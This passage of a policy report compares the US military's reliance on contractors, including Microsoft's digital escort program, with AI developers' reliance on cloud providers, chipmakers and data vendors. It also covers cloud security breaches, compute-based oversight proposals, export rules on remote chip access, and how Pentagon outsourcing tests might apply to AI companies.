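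The September requirements do more about the escorts' lack of skill. An engineer in a friendly country might take a bribe, or a hacker might take over his account, and a ban on four countries wouldn't help an unskilled escort notice. Escorts now "must be technically qualified" in the particular code or system they are giving someone access to, ProPublica reported, though this will do little if a short training course is enough to qualify them. Cloud providers must also keep logs that identify the escort and the foreign worker, including the worker's country of origin, and record the commands run and the settings changed.

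The act also required Hegseth to brief the congressional defense committees by June 1, 2026, and then every year for three years, on how well the controls worked and on any security incidents, ProPublica reported. The act also led to an audit of access by contractors in countries of concern, which the DoD Office of Inspector General announced in March 2026 in *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors*.

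### Whether anyone misused the access

No public evidence shows that an engineer used the escort system to steal data or damage the department's systems. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, said American spies "would love to have had access like that", and wondered whether it might explain some past security problems. He didn't link it to a particular attack.

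The best-known recent theft from Microsoft's government customers doesn't show that link either. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into the cloud mailboxes of senior American officials and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. A federal review board blamed security lapses at Microsoft, but its published report didn't mention escorts. Coker and Sherman, who both served on the board, didn't recall it discussing escorts.

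In August 2025 Hegseth ordered a separate investigation into whether anyone in the program had harmed the department's cloud. According to the podcast episode, released in July 2026, the Pentagon told ProPublica it couldn't comment on whether the investigation had found anything.

The lack of a known attack is only weak evidence that none happened. A malicious command entered by an escort would have come from an authorized American during scheduled maintenance, so security software looking for intruders might have ignored it. Investigators can review whatever logs Microsoft kept, but they have to determine which of many thousands of old commands did something other than what the engineer claimed. They have more time and expertise for this than the escorts did, but any malicious command they find may have been affecting the department's systems for years.

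## Where a commercial AI developer's dependence differs from a military's

Militaries and AI developers can both come to depend on outsiders for work they can no longer do or judge themselves. The table compares the United States military with a commercial developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

| Question | United States military | Commercial AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| What legal power does it have over suppliers? | Contracts, security clearances, criminal law and priority orders | Contracts and lawsuits |
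| Who suffers if a supplier fails? | Its own soldiers, the public it defends and sometimes allies | Its shareholders and customers, and possibly people with no connection to it |
| May cost or speed override risk? | Not where the government would lose control of a mission, at least on paper | Yes, unless a law or the developer's own policy prevents it |
| Is the supplier an investor or a competitor? | Rarely | Often, in the case of cloud providers |
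| Does the supplier serve rivals? | For weapons, only with the government's permission | Usually |
| How easily can it replace the supplier? | Often with difficulty for weapons, more easily for ordinary services | Fairly easily for data, with difficulty for computing, hardly at all for the most advanced chips |

### Legal power, harm and cost

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, has let the Defense Department put priority ratings on orders. A company that receives a rated order must generally accept it and fill it before unrated ones, and it can face criminal penalties for willfully refusing. AI developers can't place such orders, and if a chip company couldn't fill both a rated order and a developer's order on time, the developer would have to wait.

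A contractor's employee who gives away military secrets can go to prison. So can someone who steals a developer's trade secrets, but a prosecutor, not the developer, decides whether to bring the case. The developer can sue, usually after the damage has happened, and may not recover much. Amazon's standard cloud agreement limits damages to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, though a customer as large as Anthropic would negotiate its own terms.

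A developer also has less reason than a government to pay for protection, because much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion, and that a defense costing $400 million a year would cut the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. The defense would save the developer an average of only $100 million a year, so the developer would lose money by paying for it. The average saving would be $1.1 billion a year if everyone's losses were counted. Governments can ignore harm to outsiders too. When American-funded mechanics left the Afghan air force, Afghans suffered most of the consequences.

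The Pentagon's rules put reducing risk ahead of saving money when control of a mission is at stake, while AI developers mostly set their own rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They report that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to write some practices into law. The difference is smaller in practice than in the rules, since the Pentagon accepted Microsoft's digital escorts.

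### Investors, rivals and replacements

Suppliers with a financial tie to an AI developer tend to be investors in it, and they may also build rival models. Defense contractors cannot buy a share of the military they supply, and they do not compete with it. When the Pentagon has a financial tie to a supplier, it is usually the investor, as in 2025, when it agreed to put $400 million into the mining company MP Materials to secure a supply of rare-earth magnets.

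A data vendor can normally sell to all of an AI developer's American competitors, whereas a missile contractor needs a license to sell abroad and won't get one for sales to an enemy. The developer may also benefit from sharing a vendor with its competitors, through shared costs and warnings.

The military isn't always more able to change suppliers. Only one American shipyard builds aircraft carriers, and by the Pentagon's count the number of its main aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 in the 1990s to five. A developer can drop a data vendor in weeks, as Meta did with Mercor, but would need much longer to replace a large cloud provider. Neither the developer nor the rival clouds it might turn to could replace TSMC in the near term.

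### Security at large cloud companies

Relying on outside suppliers may make a developer safer. Large cloud companies already have the security departments that a young AI company has to build while it grows. In 2024 Microsoft said it had the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time on security, many times the entire staff of OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. Large cloud companies also store government secrets and have decades of experience with attacks on other customers, and each security improvement they make protects every developer they host.

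In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) find that cloud providers' guards, locks, software updates and network defenses give customers a baseline of security that many could not reach alone. They think a developer that uses a careful provider and follows good practice is probably well protected against most opportunistic attackers, but they consider these measures "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers.

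AI companies' own systems have also been vulnerable. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, though not from the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI rented its computing from Microsoft, but Microsoft's data centers couldn't protect messages that employees sent on other systems.

Serious breaches have also happened at the largest cloud companies:

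- In the 2023 theft of American officials' email, Chinese hackers forged logins with a stolen Microsoft signing key. The State Department discovered the break-in because it was paying for more detailed activity logs.
- Later that year, Russian intelligence hackers got into Microsoft by guessing the password to an old test account. They read senior executives' email and eventually reached some of the company's source code.
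- In 2019 a former Amazon engineer took data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One's storage on Amazon's cloud. She got in through a badly configured firewall that the bank was responsible for.

These cases show that one stolen key at a provider can expose many customers at once, and that a customer with good logs may notice an attack before the provider does. The Capital One case shows that a developer can't leave all of its security to a provider, because customers of large clouds remain responsible for their own accounts, software and staff. The cases don't show that a developer would do better alone, since the governments whose hackers breached Microsoft would also be a formidable threat to a company with a tenth of Microsoft's staff.

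A large cloud therefore probably protects against criminals better than a young company's own server room, as long as the developer handles its share of the security. This advantage doesn't cover theft by the cloud company itself, a possibility Oliver Habryka raised about Anthropic's weights. It is also weaker for the smaller clouds that developers have been adding, which have had less time and money to build their defenses.

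### Cloud providers as a check on developers

A developer that rents its computing can't easily hide a large training run from the provider. Heim and colleagues propose using the provider's visibility for regulation. Governments already require banks to verify their customers and report suspicious payments, and cloud providers could do something similar for the few customers able to train the most advanced models. Providers could keep records, check developers' reports to the government against them, and cut off customers that broke the rules.

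Much of the information is on the bill. If a customer rents N chips for t seconds, each chip can do at most F calculations a second, and training achieves a share u of that speed, then the most computing the customer can have put into one model is

C = N × F × u × t

Very few customers rent enough chips to reach the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order, 10²⁶ calculations, within 90 days. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so at 34% of that speed a developer would need about 38,000 of them. Heim and colleagues give a figure of around 60,000 for the same chip, period and efficiency, which would be right for a chip about two-thirds as fast.

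The bill gives only an upper limit on the computing used to train any one model, because the customer may have trained ten small models or used the machines to answer users. Providers can often tell these uses apart by how much power the machines draw and how they exchange data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often already collected such measurements to improve their services. Heim and colleagues also cite a study in which software identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten kinds of AI model was running.

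That accuracy may not be high enough. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are reportable training runs, and its software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 of the others, so only about one flag in six would be correct. The provider would have to ask customers about the flagged jobs before reporting anyone. The researchers also ran most of the study's jobs themselves, and real customers' work would be more varied.

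Cloud providers normally have to look at confidential code and data to find out what a model is learning from or whether the developer has run a particular safety test. Confidential computing might one day let a developer prove such facts without revealing anything else. It would hide the weights from the provider but not the electricity use, so the provider could still spot a large run.

A developer could try to stay under a threshold by splitting a run among several providers. Heim and colleagues expect this to be hard because each new generation of models has needed roughly ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers, all with enough chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less confident. They worry that better methods of training across distant sites could let a country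 combine many data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each. They also say that most of the verification methods they review need years of research before they can be used. They assume that a government is trying to cheat, whereas Heim and colleagues mostly have companies in mind, which may explain much of the difference.

### Privacy, secrecy and conflicts of interest

The privacy objection is strongest for ordinary cloud customers, whose personal files a government might want to see. Heim and colleagues would limit the checks to a few large companies, and they note that privacy laws protect individuals more than businesses. Foreign customers may still worry that a safety check could be used for spying. In 2022 the United States used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts.

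Commercial secrecy is a harder problem. A competitor could use records of power use and data traffic to work out when a developer started training its next model, how large the model was and whether the training run had stopped early. Cloud providers already hold many of these records, and a reporting duty would give the providers a reason to study them more closely. The law could require a separate team to do this work, but developers would have trouble checking that the team kept its findings from colleagues who build rival models.

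A provider's financial interests can also distort its reports. A provider that owns part of a developer gains when the developer moves fast, so it may overlook a violation. Heim and colleagues say this creates "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", and suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, licenses for providers and limits on the closest partnerships. A provider that competes with a developer could instead report a doubtful violation to delay the developer's training run. Google both owns shares in Anthropic and competes with it, so it might have reasons to do either.

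Lock-in is dangerous because a provider that can enforce rules by shutting down a reckless training run can also shut down a careful one. Heim and colleagues propose that governments set formal rules for when developers may lose access, with a way to appeal. This would protect developers somewhat more than a contract with a 90-day exit clause does.

### Rules on checking customers

The United States came closest to the plan in *Governing Through the Cloud* under the 2023 executive order. The order required companies with very large computing clusters to report them, and led to a proposal that American cloud providers verify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the proposal became final.

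The United States now uses customer checks mainly to keep computing away from China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed some chip exports to China only if the recipient screened out unauthorized remote users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a much broader November 2026 rule on renting computing to Chinese customers.

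Under that rule, suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide companies based in China or certain other countries with more than a set amount of computing. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In 90 days at 34% efficiency, 750 H100s could do about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations, a fiftieth of the 2023 reporting threshold. The rule therefore covers companies renting far too little computing to train a leading model quickly.

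National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chip suppliers are expected to keep records of whether foreign data centers have checked who owns their customers. If a data center won't answer, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says that data centers may also need information about their customers' customers, which existing contracts may not entitle them to. AI developers have the same problem when they try to learn about a data vendor's subcontractors.

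The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau had advised that renting out computing wasn't subject to its export rules, and had supported a bill that would have given it authority over such rentals. WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reported that the House has passed a remote-access bill. The Bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. The rule took effect on November 19, and data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days from then to get a license.

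None of this makes American cloud providers a check on American developers. The November rule covers who rents the chips and how many, and doesn't require Amazon or Google to report what Anthropic is training or whether it has tested the result. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and The Vanguard USA, the rule also removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models that the previous administration had introduced and nobody had enforced.

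### Owning and renting data centers

A developer that owns its data centers chooses the guards, reads the entry logs and doesn't have to reveal its computing plans to a competitor. It also has no cloud contract that a provider could end. Ownership removes the threat of theft ordered by a cloud provider's executives, but it does much less to reduce the risks from the other suppliers in this report, as the table shows.

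| Failure | Developers affected that mainly rent | Developers affected that own large data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor breach | OpenAI and Anthropic, as customers | Google and Meta, as customers |
| Irregular incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google and Meta |
| Scale AI's public files | | Google, Meta and xAI |
| December 2024 power failure | OpenAI | |
| Delay at the Denton data center | OpenAI | |

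The failures that reached both groups came from data and testing companies. Only OpenAI appears in the last two rows, but owners also face power failures and construction delays. Owners can decide for themselves which work to restart first, whereas OpenAI needed its provider's help to switch its databases.

A developer that owns its data centers is also still exposed to theft by its own employees. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in AI data centers that Google owned. Prosecutors said he had copied the material into a note-taking app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

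Few companies fit neatly into either group. Meta has enormous data centers, but in 2025 it agreed to pay CoreWeave up to $14.2 billion for more computing. Anthropic's planned leases of whole sites fall in between. Because the company has committed to minimum payments to Google and Amazon, it already shares one of an owner's main risks, that of paying for machines it may not need, but it lacks an owner's control of the site.

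A developer that owns its computing hardware also loses the outside check that a cloud provider might offer. Heim and colleagues warn that when the developer and the computing provider are the same company, it has an incentive to hide violations from regulators. They suggest that government inspectors may have to visit instead. So although ownership could make a model harder to steal, it could also make a reckless training run easier to hide.

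### The military's tests applied to AI developers

Some of the Pentagon's tests for contracting out work would apply almost unchanged to an AI developer, but others assume powers or duties that a company doesn't have.

| Military test | Does it carry over? | What it would mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgment | Unchanged | Its staff can tell whether bought data is good and whether an outside test was sound |
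| Decisions specified and approved | Unchanged | A vendor may fix a typing error in a task, but needs approval to change the scoring |
| Core capability | Unchanged | It keeps enough staff to build some environments and run some tests itself |
| Someone to take over | Unchanged | It knows which supplier could step in, and how many months that would take |
| Ability to expand in a crisis | Altered | It plans for losing chips as well as people, and may be able to postpone some work |
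| Protection of information | Altered | It considers the supplier's owners and other customers, since it can't issue security clearances |
| Reliability of the contractor | Altered | It includes the chance that a supplier withdraws to help its own competing model |
| Trade secrets | Altered | It may have no in-house alternative if it can't protect the secret |
| Risk before cost | Altered | It counts harm to outsiders, which its accounts leave out |
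| Inherently governmental functions | No counterpart | No similar law reserves work for its own employees |

In practice, the test for a crisis differs most between a military and a developer. Suppose a provider that supplies 30% of a developer's computing withdraws just as demand rises by 20%, and the developer can get 5% more work out of its remaining machines. It can then do 0.7 × 1.05 / 1.2, or about 61%, of the work required. The developer can respond by delaying its next model and using the training machines to serve customers, though it would lose money and perhaps its lead. An army with the same shortfall can't postpone an enemy's attack and may have to leave a border undefended.

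A developer can apply most of the tests without bringing whole departments in-house. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy advises agencies to look at the separate activities within a function, because some may need government staff while others don't. In testing, for example, a developer could have a contractor build the simulated network but use its own staff to confirm that the network had no internet connection and to watch the runs. The Office also says that agencies can often fix excessive dependence by assigning more people to manage contracts, without giving up contractors. Microsoft's escorts show that this works only if the supervisors understand the work.

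A developer could adopt its own version of the rule on inherently governmental work, such as letting only employees choose what a model is rewarded for, approve its release or hold the keys to its weights. Congress wrote the government's definition into law, so an agency can't change it to meet a deadline. But a developer's board could change the company's rule at any time unless a regulator, a contract or a court prevented it.
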